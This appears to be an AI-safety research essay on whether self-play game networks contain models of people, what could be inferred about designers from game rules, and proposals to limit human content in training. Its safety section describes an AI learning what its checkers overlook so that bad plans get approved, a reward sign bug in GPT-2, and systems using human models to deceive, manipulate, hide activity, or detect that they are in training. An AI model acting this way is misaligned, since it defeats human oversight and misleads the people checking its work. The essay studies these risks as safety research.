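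A useful definition of a human model would require the system to contain something specific to people, such as an estimate of a player's skill, that affects its predictions. Defining it as anything inside a system that lets someone predict human behaviour would be less useful. AlphaGo Zero's whole policy would then qualify, because it predicts half of a professional's moves, and so would any other strong Go player.

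Maia-2 meets this stricter requirement, because it receives players' ratings and uses them. Jiao and colleagues varied the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed. They tested for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, using probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict whether a concept is present from the network's internal numbers. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

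In positions where Maia-2's top prediction changes with the player's rating, it chose the best move only 14.4% of the time for the lowest rating group. Retraining just the final layer raised this to 82.8%. The network apparently still had the information needed to find the better move when it predicted a weak one. Some of the improvement may have come from the retraining itself, since each new layer specialised in one concept and did much worse on others. Still, the experiment suggests that Maia-2 represents the position in much the same way for players of all ratings and uses the rating to predict which move a particular player would make.

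Similar experiments could look for a representation of people in a self-play network. One could test whether the network gives more probability to common human mistakes than to equally bad moves that people rarely play. A positive result would suggest such a representation but not prove it, because some mistakes are tempting to any player who can't look far enough ahead.

A better test would use the earlier positions that AlphaZero receives. Researchers could take one position and give the network two histories leading to it, one with typical beginners' moves and one with typical masters' moves. If the network tracked skill, its predictions for the next move should shift towards beginners' mistakes when it is given the beginners' history. Researchers could then use a probe to look for an internal estimate of skill. Because beginners and masters tend to reach different kinds of positions,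 the probe might only be detecting that difference, so the researchers would also have to change the estimate directly and see whether the predicted moves became weaker in the way human moves do.

AlphaZero's network would probably show no such effect. The same program always played both sides in its training games, so estimating a player's strength would have done little to improve its predictions.

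## What could be inferred about people from the artifacts alone

Self-play networks probably contain no model of people, but an ideal reasoner with access to the same inputs might be able to build one.

### Designers as hypotheses

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for updating beliefs on evidence. Let A be an artifact, such as the rules of chess or the source code of AlphaZero, and let D be a hypothesis about its designers. Then

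P(D | A) ∝ P(A | D) · P(D)

P(D) is the probability the reader gave the hypothesis before seeing the artifact. P(A | D), the likelihood, is the probability that designers of that kind would produce this artifact. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the reader divides each product by the sum of the products for all the hypotheses.

An artifact favours one hypothesis about its makers over another only if it is more likely under the first. Almost any designers might give both players the same pieces, so we can infer little about the designers of chess from this feature. A limit of exactly 50 moves is more informative, because some designers would be much more likely than others to choose that number.

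Information theory limits how much a reader can learn this way. On average, the artifact provides

I(D; A) = H(A) − H(A | D) ≤ H(A)

bits of information about the designers. H(A), the entropy, measures the reader's uncertainty about the artifact before seeing it. H(A | D) is the uncertainty that would remain if the reader already knew which hypothesis about the designers was true, since the same people could have made a different game on another day.

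A similar limit applies to any single artifact. If a reader gave the artifact a probability of 2⁻ⁿ before seeing it, then seeing it can make a hypothesis about its designers at most 2ⁿ times as probable. The rules of Go fit into a program of 4,744 bits, so n is at most 4,744 for a reader who gives each program of k bits a probability of 2⁻ᵏ.

How much of this information a reader can use depends on what the reader already knows about possible designers. If a reader can list many kinds of designer but has no idea how their choices would differ, P(A | D) is the same for every D. H(A | D) then equals H(A), and the reader can learn nothing about the designers from the artifact, however long it is.

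### What a limit of 50 suggests

Suppose a reader knows that a game's limit on moves without progress lies between 20 and 100, and wants to infer which number base its designers count in. The probabilities here are invented. With probability 0.9, designers choose a multiple of their base, and every multiple in the range is equally likely. Otherwise, they choose any of the 81 integers in the range at random.

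There are nine multiples of ten in the range, and 50 is one of them. There are seven multiples of twelve, and 50 isn't one. The likelihoods are

P(50 | base ten) = 0.9/9 + 0.1/81 ≈ 0.101

P(50 | base twelve) = 0.1/81 ≈ 0.0012

A limit of 50 is about 82 times as likely under base ten as under base twelve, which is about 6.4 bits of evidence (log₂ 82). A reader who first thought the two bases equally likely would now give base ten a probability of 82/83, or 98.8%.

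Base twelve is an easy rival to beat, though. Other bases explain the number well:

| Counting base | Multiples from 20 to 100 | Probability of choosing 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.101 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.0012 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.226 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.451 |

Base ten is less than twice as good an explanation as base five, and base fifty is more than four times as good as base ten. Any argument against base fifty has to rely on prior knowledge, such as how hard it is to learn 50 different digits. If a reader starts with equal probabilities for every base from 2 to 20, base ten ends up at 51% and base five at 27%. If the range extends to 60, base fifty ends up at 49% and base ten at 11%.

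The inference also depends on the unit. AlphaZero's games stop after 100 half-moves without progress, and someone reading the input might not know that chess players count two half-moves as one move, which makes the limit 50. If the range is 40 to 200 half-moves and the other assumptions stay the same, base twenty explains a limit of 100 nearly twice as well as base ten does. Base twenty explains a limit of 50 no better than base twelve does.

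The figure of 0.9 is also debatable, because people have proposed or used limits such as 24 and 75 moves, which aren't multiples of ten. If designers choose a multiple of their base only half the time, the ratio between base ten and base twelve falls from 82 to 10 (3.3 bits).

Some numbers would be natural choices in any base, such as AlphaGo Zero's maximum game length of 722, which is twice the number of points on the board. Someone reading the source code hardly needs to infer the base from the choice of numbers, because the code writes them with ten different digits.

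### Other inferences

The same method applies to other features of the games and programs. The grades in this table are rough judgements of how strongly the evidence would support each inference for a reader who already knows something about living things and machines.

| Inference about the designers | Evidence | Input reader | Code reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have limited patience | Limits on moves without progress and on game length | Moderate | Moderate |
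| They have imperfect memories | A position must appear three times for a draw, though two would be enough | Weak | Weak |
| They like balanced contests | Komi in Go | Moderate | Strong |
| They use binary computers | Settings that are powers of two | Moderate | Near certain |
| They see or think in flat images | Flat boards and feature planes | Weak | Weak |
| They have three kinds of colour receptor | Red, green and blue planes in Atari | Moderate | Moderate |

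Stopping long games is evidence of limited patience, but it also saves computing time, which is a strong rival explanation. Neither reader could easily tell how patient the designers were, because the chess inputs include the number of moves but not the time they took. A game of 100 moves could have lasted an hour or many years.

The evidence about memory is even weaker. The extra appearance allows for accidental repetition, but the designers might have had perfect memories and liked the number three, or they might have copied the rule from an older game.

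A taste for balance is easier to infer from Go than from chess. The matching armies in chess could reflect that taste, but they also shorten the rules, since one description covers both sides. Komi, the 7.5 points added to White's score, makes the rules of Go longer, and its main effect is to bring the players' chances closer together. A code reader can see the 7.5 directly, while an input reader would have to infer komi from results in which Black leads on the board and still loses.

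A reader of the code would find evidence of binary computers in the 256 filters in each layer and the 2,048 or 4,096 positions in each training step, all of which are powers of two. Only five of the 3,841 integers from 256 to 4,096 are powers of two, or about one in 770. A reader of the inputs has less evidence, but might notice that no chess game runs past 512 half-moves, which is also a power of two.

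Flat boards are weak evidence about their designers' eyesight. They could come from creatures whose eyes form flat images, creatures that put objects on the ground, or designers with no eyes who wanted a simple way to connect a few dozen points. Colour images are better evidence, but three colour planes might reflect the cheapest available screen instead of the designers' eyes.

#### What stays out of reach

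Most facts about people have almost no effect on how likely these artifacts are. Designers could equally well have invented Go whether they were two metres or two centimetres tall, and regardless of how many limbs they had, how long they lived, what they ate or whether they raised their children. The rules don't depend on the designers' language either, although variable names in the source code would provide samples of it.

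For the same reason, most human values can't be inferred from the artifacts. Designers could write a rule that one player's win is the other's loss whether or not they are kind to each other. A reader might infer that the designers enjoy contests, but not how they treat strangers, what they consider sacred or what they would sacrifice for a friend.

A message designed to inform can convey much more. René Heller set six questions about the senders of a mock alien message, and the solutions on the Planetary Habitability Laboratory's website (2016) include a typical height of 2.45 metres and a lifespan of 180 years. The sender included these details for readers to find, whereas nobody designed the rules of chess to describe chess players.

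Removing all traces of culture is also difficult, even for people who try. Scientific American reports that Daniela de Paulis and her team ruled out language when they composed another mock alien message. They worried even about mathematics, because societies may represent the same concepts differently. This is a reason to expect small traces in game programs too, since their designers mostly had no reason to remove them.

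### How much a superintelligence could infer

A much better reasoner might need only small traces. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagines a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. Stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After six weeks, the civilisation has received a grid of 4,194,304 bits, which its scientists spend ten years studying.

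The scientists find regularities in the grid and develop several theories, one of which treats it as a projection of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives and fits this theory but not its main rival. Further grids let the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They later infer that the senders are slow and not very bright, gain access to their computer network, and build machines in their world.

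Yudkowsky argues that even this civilisation makes poor use of its data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that there is a limit, since a bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit provides no information about anything it has zero correlation with. But he thinks people wrongly assume that any limit must be low.

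The bound for Go supports him on this. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A limit of 4,744 bits is far too high to rule out any particular inference about people.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replied in 2023 that many different theories would fit the same few frames. The apple could be falling because masses attract each other, because the ground exerts a constant force, or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. The simplest of these theories don't need a huge unseen mass, so a preference for simplicity counts against the true explanation.

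Two falling apples would seem to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since they fall side by side instead of towards each other. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. More video wouldn't help much, because later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones showed. To measure the attraction between small masses, physicists had to build equipment that kept out wind and vibration.

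The post illustrates its argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that produced them included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so no observer, however intelligent, could correctly infer from the pictures that either theory governed them.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims, and both can be right. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, and titotal argues that a few frames wouldn't make it probable. An ideal reasoner that considers every computable theory has general relativity on its list before it sees an apple, but the list is so long that being on it means little without evidence that favours the theory.

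Coming up with the right theory can still be hard for a reasoner that isn't ideal. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that finding patterns in data doesn't explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity, because there was so little data. Someone had to propose the theory before anyone could test it. The input reader and the code reader don't have this difficulty, because by definition they can consider every hypothesis.

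Inferring facts about people from game rules alone runs into the problem titotal describes, that many hypotheses fit the same evidence. A reader of the rules of chess might hypothesize that the designers had ten fingers and counted in tens, but creatures with other hands and other number bases would also be possible. The reader could learn exactly what each rule does by simulating as much chess as it liked. A second game by the same designers would do more to separate the hypotheses, but the reader could not ask for one.

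The scientists in Yudkowsky's story also get evidence that the rules of a game don't contain. Later frames show the senders moving objects and trying to teach a word, and the scientists work out the senders' psychology only after seeing this. Before then, they have learned a great deal of physics but very little about the senders.

### Preferences in an arranged world

People's surroundings can contain evidence of what they want, because people have spent time arranging them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In one example, a robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been living. It has never seen her act, but it can see an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor.

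Suppose two equally short routes cross the room, and one goes over the vase. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the chance that it survives ten trips is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she cares about it, it will almost certainly survive. The unbroken vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares.

The algorithm does this calculation for every possible past. It describes Alice's preferences with a set of numbers, θ, that give the reward she gets from each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. The probability of the room's present state, s₀, is

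p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

where the sum covers every series of states and actions that ends in s₀. The algorithm then looks for the θ that best explains the present state, taking into account which values were plausible beforehand.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot had no instructions. It found two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and started to harvest more. In another, it inferred that she wanted a toy train to keep running, and put a new battery in it. Methods that only penalised changes to the room failed at both tasks.

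The algorithm needs a lot of information before it starts:

- It knows how every action changes the world. Otherwise it couldn't tell which features of the room were Alice's doing.
- Its programmers have chosen the features she might care about.
- It assumes that she usually chooses actions that serve her preferences, with some randomness.
- It has an estimate of how long she has been there. Two apples collected in a few minutes suggest that she wants apples, but two collected in a year suggest that she doesn't.

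The method can also miss a preference that Alice had no occasion to act on. In one test, the vase was far from any route she would have taken, so its survival wasn't evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot broke it. When the researchers left Alice's starting point uncertain, the algorithm considered pasts in which she could have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a choice that people have made without intending to communicate. In its example, a carpet beside a paved path to the same place looks as if nobody has ever walked on it. A robot can infer that people have avoided the carpet, but only if walking on it would have left footprints.

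#### Applying the method to chess

People have also shaped the rules of chess over a long time, so a reader could try to infer their preferences from the present rules. Those preferences might concern the share of draws, the first player's advantage and the length of a game. For each possible set of preferences, the reader would estimate how likely players who held them were to end up with modern chess.

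A reader with the simulator could use self-play to test altered rules, as Tomašev and colleagues did. This would show what players gave up by keeping the rules they have.

The simulator doesn't contain the rest of what Shah and colleagues' algorithm needs, which is how players proposed and adopted new rules and whether chess took an afternoon or 1,400 years to develop. Castling is better evidence of what players liked if millions of them kept it for centuries than if one person wrote the rules in an afternoon, when it may have been a whim. As with the distant vase, a rule's absence may not show that players rejected it, because they may never have thought of it.

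Mistaken beliefs make the problem harder. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) finds that a few actions often fit several combinations of preferences, false beliefs and biases. The volunteers in its experiments also gave a range of explanations for the same behaviour.

The 50-move rule in chess could reflect either a preference or a mistake. Players once believed that 50 moves were enough for any win, but a reader working from the rule alone, and assuming that its designers understood endgames, would conclude that they wanted long wins to count as draws. Only the historical record shows that the mistake came first.

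### Inferring societies from their games

Anthropologists have tried to connect games with the societies that play them. In *Games in Culture*, Roberts, Arth and Bush (1959) defined a game as organised play with competition, two or more sides, agreed rules and a way to determine the winner. They sorted games by whether they involved strategy, chance or physical skill, and compared about 50 societies. They concluded that strategy games are models of social interaction and are more likely to be found in societies with social classes and more political organisation.

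A follow-up, *Game Involvement in Adults* (Sutton-Smith, Roberts and Kozelka, 1963), looked for similar links within a single society. It used three national surveys and reported that adults' taste for strategy games fitted the theory's predictions about their upbringing.

The theory would let someone who found a chessboard infer that its owners probably had social classes, but it has had trouble with counterexamples. In *Strategic interactions*, de Voogt (2017) studied the Ju|’hoan, an egalitarian people of Botswana and Namibia who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. They play card games, a version of mancala (a family of African board games in which players move seeds between holes), and a strategy game of their own called n!àì.

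In n!àì, two players throw out an arm in time with music. The "lightning" side wins if both players use their right arms or both use their left, and the "steenbok" (a small antelope) side wins if they use opposite arms. Teams put their best players at the ends of the line, where they play most often. In one long session, a player won about 70% of the exchanges with a particular opponent, so the results aren't just luck.

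Mancala allows a larger test because its many versions differ in complexity. *Mancala board games and origins of entrepreneurship in Africa* (Mkondiwa, 2020) matched games to 102 African ethnic groups. Of the groups with more levels of political organisation, 53% played complex versions, compared with 59% of the others. The study still found no link after accounting for farming and the slave trade. However, it compares complex games with simpler ones, while the original theory was about whether a society had any strategy games at all.

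Mkondiwa also questions the political scientist James Robinson's suggestion that mancala, with its equal seeds, reflects egalitarian societies, while chess, with its kings and pawns, reflects societies with ranks. The basic structure of chess can't closely describe every society that adopted it. De Voogt notes that most board and card games cross cultural borders with few changes to their rules.

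A group's whole collection of games may be better evidence about the group than any single game. In *Games and enculturation*, Leisterer-Peoples, Ross and colleagues (2021) studied 168 games from 25 groups that speak Austronesian languages, a family found mainly in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. Groups that often fought outsiders, or relied on hunting together on land, played more cooperative games, while groups with more internal violence played more competitive ones. The researchers suggest that games teach children skills they will need as adults.

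A reader of AlphaZero couldn't safely use this finding. DeepMind picked chess, shogi and Go for research, so they aren't a fair sample of the games people play. All three are competitive games for two, and a reader who took them as representative would conclude that humans never play on the same side. To establish the connection, Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues also needed detailed records of each group's wars, food and social structure, and a family tree of the languages.

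### Recovering the rules of a Roman game

Archaeologists sometimes have a board but no rules. *Ludus Coriovalli* (Crist, Piette and colleagues, 2026) studies a piece of limestone about 21 centimetres long from Heerlen in the Netherlands, once the Roman town of Coriovallum. Its carved lines form a pattern that matches no known game. The stone is smoother along some lines than others, and one diagonal is especially worn.

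The researchers asked which rules would cause that pattern of wear if players slid hard pieces along the lines. They combined six readings of the board with rules from traditional European games, which gave 130 possible configurations. AI players using Ludii, the software for modelling traditional games, played 1,000 rounds of each. The researchers then compared the wear on the stone with how often the pieces moved along each line.

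Nine of the 130 configurations matched the wear on the stone. All nine were blocking games, in which one player tries to trap the other's pieces, and seven had four pieces against two. If all 130 were equally likely beforehand, narrowing them to nine provided about 3.9 bits of information. The researchers think a four-against-two blocking game is a likely candidate, but accept that other rules could cause the same wear and that the stone may not have been a game board.

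All nine were blocking games, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because at least 112 of the 130 candidates were variations of one Scandinavian blocking game, haretavl. Nine configurations drawn at random would all have been blocking games at least a quarter of the time. The result is better evidence of which blocking game people played than of whether they played one.

Most of the knowledge used in this study came from sources other than the stone. The researchers knew the size of Roman playing pieces, how abrasion affects limestone, and the rules of European games recorded many centuries later. They also considered that right-handed players might favour one side of the board. Piette told KWABC that the "real strength" of the research was its database of games (*How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1,800-year-old Roman board game*, 2026).

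An input reader has the complete rules but no physical board, the reverse of the archaeologist's problem. The simulator contains no wear, fingerprints or broken pieces, and the reader has no other games to compare it with. An archaeologist with only the rules of chess would probably learn less about its players than Crist and colleagues could learn from a worn board and the records of other games.

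### Why training doesn't lead to these inferences

A self-play network has no use for conclusions about its designers. Training rewards it for predicting the search probabilities and the final result. Let R stand for the rules and the program that plays both sides, and let D be any fact about the designers. Then

P(z | s, R, D) = P(z | s, R)

where s is the position and z the result. Once the rules and the players are fixed, knowing more about the designers doesn't improve the prediction. The same applies to the search probabilities.

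The network can already learn the limit on moves without progress from the results of games, so it gains nothing from the idea that creatures who count in tens would like the number 50. Facts about the designers also can't help it tell a winning position from a losing one, because the designers are the same in every game.

Knowing about the designers could help a network before it has seen enough games, just as it helps people who see a key in an Atari game. But a network with random weights starts without that knowledge, and AlphaZero's 44 million chess games made such shortcuts unnecessary. The penalty on large weights also slightly discourages extra computation that doesn't improve the predictions.

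A system that trains on many human-made games benefits more from learning design habits than one that trains on a single game. If keys open doors in 50 games, expecting the same in the next one will save time. The update rule that DiscoRL learned from Atari games could have picked up some of these patterns without representing the designers, since the patterns are useful without any knowledge of who designed the games.

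The incentive changes more when people are part of the environment. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports evidence that agents trained around real or simulated humans learn those humans' preferences because this helps them reach their own goals. It finds that agents in environments without humans don't learn them. Chess self-play is an environment without humans, since the only other player is a copy of the program.

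## Whether the human content matters for safety, and how to reduce it

A reader could infer only a little about people from a chess program, and that information matters for safety only if an AI system could use it to do harm. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar and Garrabrant, describes several kinds of harm that human models make more likely. Most of these harms require far more information about people than a board game contains.

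### The case for AI without human models

Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people check its plans before construction. The check is most useful if the AI has no model of what the checkers tend to approve. With such a model, it may find plans that only look good to them.

In a hypothetical example, half of the AI's plans are good, and the checkers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90% of the approved plans are good. If the AI has learned what the checkers overlook, they might approve 80% of the bad ones, and the share of approved plans that are good falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 53%.

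Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. They accept that some of the problem remains without human models, because developers who discard all versions whose plans look bad will also tend to end up with a version that fools them. But the pressure is weaker, because developers discard versions much less often than a training process adjusts a system.

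Programming errors are also more dangerous in a system that has information about human preferences. In one mild example, OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and a term that kept the text natural. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, because OpenAI had told the raters to give such text very low scores. A system with no information about what people dislike couldn't fail in this way.

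Human models would also help a faulty system deceive people, hide its activity or find holes in their security. Someone could threaten human values to control a system that correctly cares about them. A very detailed model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally. A system that predicts goal-directed beings may also develop goal-directed parts of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this risk only slightly.

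By 2021, Garrabrant had come to think the strongest reason to forbid a system from thinking about people at all was that developers would not have to judge its purpose in doing so. Someone inspecting the system's internal workings might be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but would find it much harder to tell whether it is modelling people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them.

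Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, discusses a plan of this kind, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools to examine its internal workings and check that it isn't thinking about anything else.

Hubinger doubts that this restriction is enough. A very capable problem-solver might still develop goals that conflict with people's, such as acquiring resources. It could also create other AI systems that do think about the outside world. STEM AI might bring large economic benefits, but it couldn't help align later systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. Its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build.

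Mathematics suits the plan because a program can check a formal proof without human judgement, just as it can score a game of chess. But DeepMind's AlphaProof builds on a language model, so it had much human content from the start.

### The replies

Rohin Shah, who led the study that inferred Alice's preferences from her room, thinks that avoiding human models sacrifices too much usefulness. He argues that each bit of information a system receives about what people want halves the number of behaviours it might adopt. The most useful systems will therefore be those that correctly interpret the most bits, and a system with enough of them understands people very well.

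On this view, games are unusual because their rules define winning completely. The rules of Go fit into 4,744 bits. Whether a transit system is good depends on where people want to go, how long they will wait and what they find unpleasant, and nobody knows how to write all of this down. Kumar and Garrabrant list the same difficulty among the drawbacks of their proposal.

Shah also expects excluding human models to reduce oversight. A system that learns only from results, as AlphaZero does, can learn with little information about people. Human feedback on how the system reached those results would add such information, so developers who want to exclude human models may have to give up checking the system's reasoning during training.

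Shah accepts that a system without human models might be safer while it is only somewhat more capable than people. But a far more capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to learn about people, and could do so quickly. He therefore expects work on avoiding human models to matter mainly if developers can build less useful systems first, perhaps because one has a large lead or all have agreed to do so.

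Garrabrant answers that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so it makes sense to work on both. A commenter on the 2019 essay gave an example with three safety measures that each work 60% of the time. At least one works about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60% of the time if they always fail together.

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, considered hiding information about people for a narrower purpose. An AI trained to answer questions honestly might instead learn to predict what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. Hiding facts about people would make that prediction harder. Christiano wrote in 2021 that moderate leakage of such facts might be fine, but that it would make him "quite uncomfortable". He worries more broadly about any safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an AI that keeps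 getting better at working things out. He prefers methods that would still work if the AI understood people well.

Another commenter on the essay argued that almost any practical ontology, meaning the set of concepts used to describe the world, is implicitly human, with quantum field theory the only possible exception. If this is right, no useful system can be free of human content. The reply was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that human origin isn't a hazard in itself. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only fundamental physics is wrong for this purpose.

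This reply seems right, and it fits Garrabrant's own view that designers can take inspiration from human reasoning without much risk. By that standard, it doesn't matter that people invented AlphaZero's tree search. In a follow-up, the commenter makes the stronger objection that developers who push hard to reduce human modelling may end up with systems that still do some of it, but in ways that are harder to detect.

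### What a chess program could contribute to each hazard

The table compares what each hazard requires with what a system gets from playing chess against itself.

| Hazard | What the system would need | What chess self-play provides |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the people who check its work | A model of what they overlook | Results that depend on the rules, with no human approval |
| Reversed values after a bug | Information about what people like and dislike | A reversed result, which would teach it to lose at chess |
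| Manipulation | A model of people's beliefs and mistakes, and a way to reach them | A few conventions, and moves on a board |
| Threats from outsiders | Concern for human values | A goal of winning at chess |
| Simulated minds with moral importance | A detailed model of a person | An opponent that is a copy of the program |
| Unexpected goal-directed parts | Practice at predicting goal-directed beings | An opponent that is trying to win |

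Only the last row gives much reason for concern. The search assumes an opponent that pursues a goal, and a far more capable system with the same kind of training might become goal-directed in a broader sense. That risk doesn't come from the human content, so removing every human convention from the rules wouldn't change it.

A few conventions show signs of binary computers and limited computing time, though, and a very capable system could perhaps use these to work out that it is in training, or what kind of machine it is running on. Most of these signs come from engineering settings, which developers can change more freely than the rules of chess.

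To manipulate anyone, the system would still have to learn what persuades people from another source, which would probably contain far more information about people than the chess program did. Moderate leakage therefore seems fine for board games. The case for reducing it is stronger for systems that learn from thousands of games or from large simulated worlds, where many small design choices could add up.

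### Removing names and numbers

The easiest change is to remove names. Organisers of general game-playing contests, in which programs have to play from rules they haven't seen before, often replace the words in the rules with nonsense so that programmers can't build in responses to particular words. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) makes similar replacements in 86 games, using placeholder terms in one version, dictionary words in another and random strings in a third. The change doesn't affect a self-play network, because only a reader of the code sees the names.

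Some information survives the substitution. The keywords of the game description language stay the same in every version. The study also gives each replaced word the same substitute in all 86 games, so a reader could compare how different games use that substitute and perhaps work out its meaning. A new set of substitutes for each game would prevent this. Random strings also seem safer than dictionary words, which are samples of a human language.

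Developers can also replace numbers with randomly chosen ones. Suppose a random number generator picks 73 from the integers between 20 and 100 as the limit on moves without progress. This result is equally likely whether the designers count in tens or in twelves, so it provides no evidence about their number base.

Drawing a new limit for every game, as KataGo does with komi, can reveal more than drawing one limit and keeping it. If each limit is a whole number drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, it has a 1/81 chance of being 100, so the chance that 100 never comes up in 1,000 games is (80/81)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about four in a million. A reader who saw these limits would soon learn the range, whose ends are round numbers in base ten. To avoid revealing this, the developers would have to choose the ends at random too.

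Training with a single random limit takes almost no extra compute, but the resulting program would misjudge some endgames under official rules. If the limit varies, the network also needs it as an input, just as KataGo needs komi. Both methods still reveal that a limit exists, which is evidence about the designers' patience.

### Training on many sets of rules

A network that trains on many games depends less on the conventions of any one of them. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new two-player games from three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting, and negotiating over resources. These and the three original games had 336 variants, of which 173 changed only the way a position is described and 163 changed the rules or the size.

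The researchers then used these games to train other language models. One small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it learned from a larger model's play. The same amount of training on the three original games gave 60.6%, so the extra variety added only about two points. Self-play then raised the score to 64.9%.

These models had already learned from human text, so the experiment is evidence that variety helps, but not that it can replace human data. *Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) reports a similar benefit for programs that learned to play Super Mario Bros. by trial and error. Training on more computer-generated levels generally improved their results on 1,000 levels they hadn't seen. To make the programs act more like humans, the researchers fine-tuned them on recordings of people playing.

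Using a variety of games can make it harder to hide the designers. If a designer has a habit that affects one game in ten, a single game will probably show no sign of it, but a collection of 300 would contain about 30 examples. Learning the habit would also help a network, just as learning that keys open doors does. Randomly generated rule changes avoid this problem better than changes people choose, but features that all the games share would remain, such as having two players with opposite interests.

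### Generating games automatically

Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a safer training environment was a procedurally generated world, which a program builds from general instructions. DeepMind's XLand is an early version of this. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes how XLand generates three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games, and adjusts the tasks in response to the agents' behavior. The agents became competent at a wide range of tasks without human demonstrations, although people still designed the space of possible worlds and games.

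*Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) compared random generation of board games with generation by language models. Ludax is a language for describing board games, modelled on Ludii, that runs quickly on graphics processors. The random method built each game by repeatedly choosing at random among the options the grammar allowed. The language models were given the grammar and some examples and asked to invent a game. Each method produced 100 games.

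| Source of the games | Playable | Potentially interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Existing games | 100% | 100% |
| Random choices from the grammar | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a language model | 95% | 83% |
| LLaMa-4-17B, a language model | 82% | 42% |

A game counted as playable if its description ran without errors. To count as potentially interesting, it also had to score more than 0.4 on a combination of six measures:

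- balance between the players;
- the share of games with a winner;
- the share that reach an end;
- how often players have more than one legal move;
- how much of the board they use;
- how often a stronger program beats a weaker one.

The score is the harmonic mean of the six measures, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. A game with 0.9 on five measures and 0.1 on the sixth has an ordinary average of 0.77, but its harmonic mean is 6 / (5/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.39, so the game fails.

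The experiment can't show that good games are extremely rare among random ones. Such rarity would make people's choice of chess strong evidence of their tastes. None of the 100 random games succeeded, but 96 failed because their descriptions didn't run, and only four reached the six measures. Even if all 100 had reached them, no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

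#### The filter

Generating random games and discarding the bad ones may be the best way to limit human content, because the amount that the filter adds has an upper bound. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the random games, each remaining game provides at most

log₂(1/f)

bits of information about the filter, on average. If one game in 10,000 passes, that is about 13 bits. The cost is the computing time spent on the other 9,999. Ludax makes this cheaper, since it ran between about 3 and 450 times as fast as Ludii in the researchers' tests, depending on the game.

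The bound doesn't cover what people put into the grammar, and it doesn't apply when a language model writes the games. A language model needs far fewer attempts because it has learned from people what games are like. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) reports a cost of $1,162 for 1,000 such games. Li and colleagues note that 126 of them passed the project's filters, which works out to about $9 per usable game. The generated games can also stay very close to human ones. The 24 examples shown in *PlayTrain* (2026) are copies of games from Atari and ProcGen, a standard collection for testing learning programs.

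An earlier project, *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024), started from human games but removed their names. The researchers trained a language model on 574 games from the Ludii library, then used it to alter 14 others over many rounds. Their filter stopped any test game that reached 50 moves per player and counted it as a draw. They chose this limit to save computing time, and acknowledge that it excludes many potentially interesting games. The limit therefore influenced which games survived, even if their own rules had no such limit.

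Some filters reveal less about human tastes than others. Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mortar*, look for rules that make a game rank players by skill. Five programs of known strength play each game, which gives ten pairs to compare. The score is

τ = (C − D) / 10

where C is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order and D is the number that finish in the wrong order. With nine pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, τ is 0.8. Anyone who wants a program to learn from a game needs skill to affect the result, whatever they find enjoyable. Choosing games for this reason is closer to an engineering setting than to a human preference.

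Mortar has plenty of human content elsewhere. A language model writes its rules, and the researchers sort them into categories such as combat and exploration. Only about 17% of its games worked, and each run of the system cost $30 to $50.

#### The language

Every generator needs a language for describing games, and that language is the hardest part to make neutral. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a fixed grammar excludes any mechanic outside its vocabulary, and that diversity measures cover only the features researchers chose.

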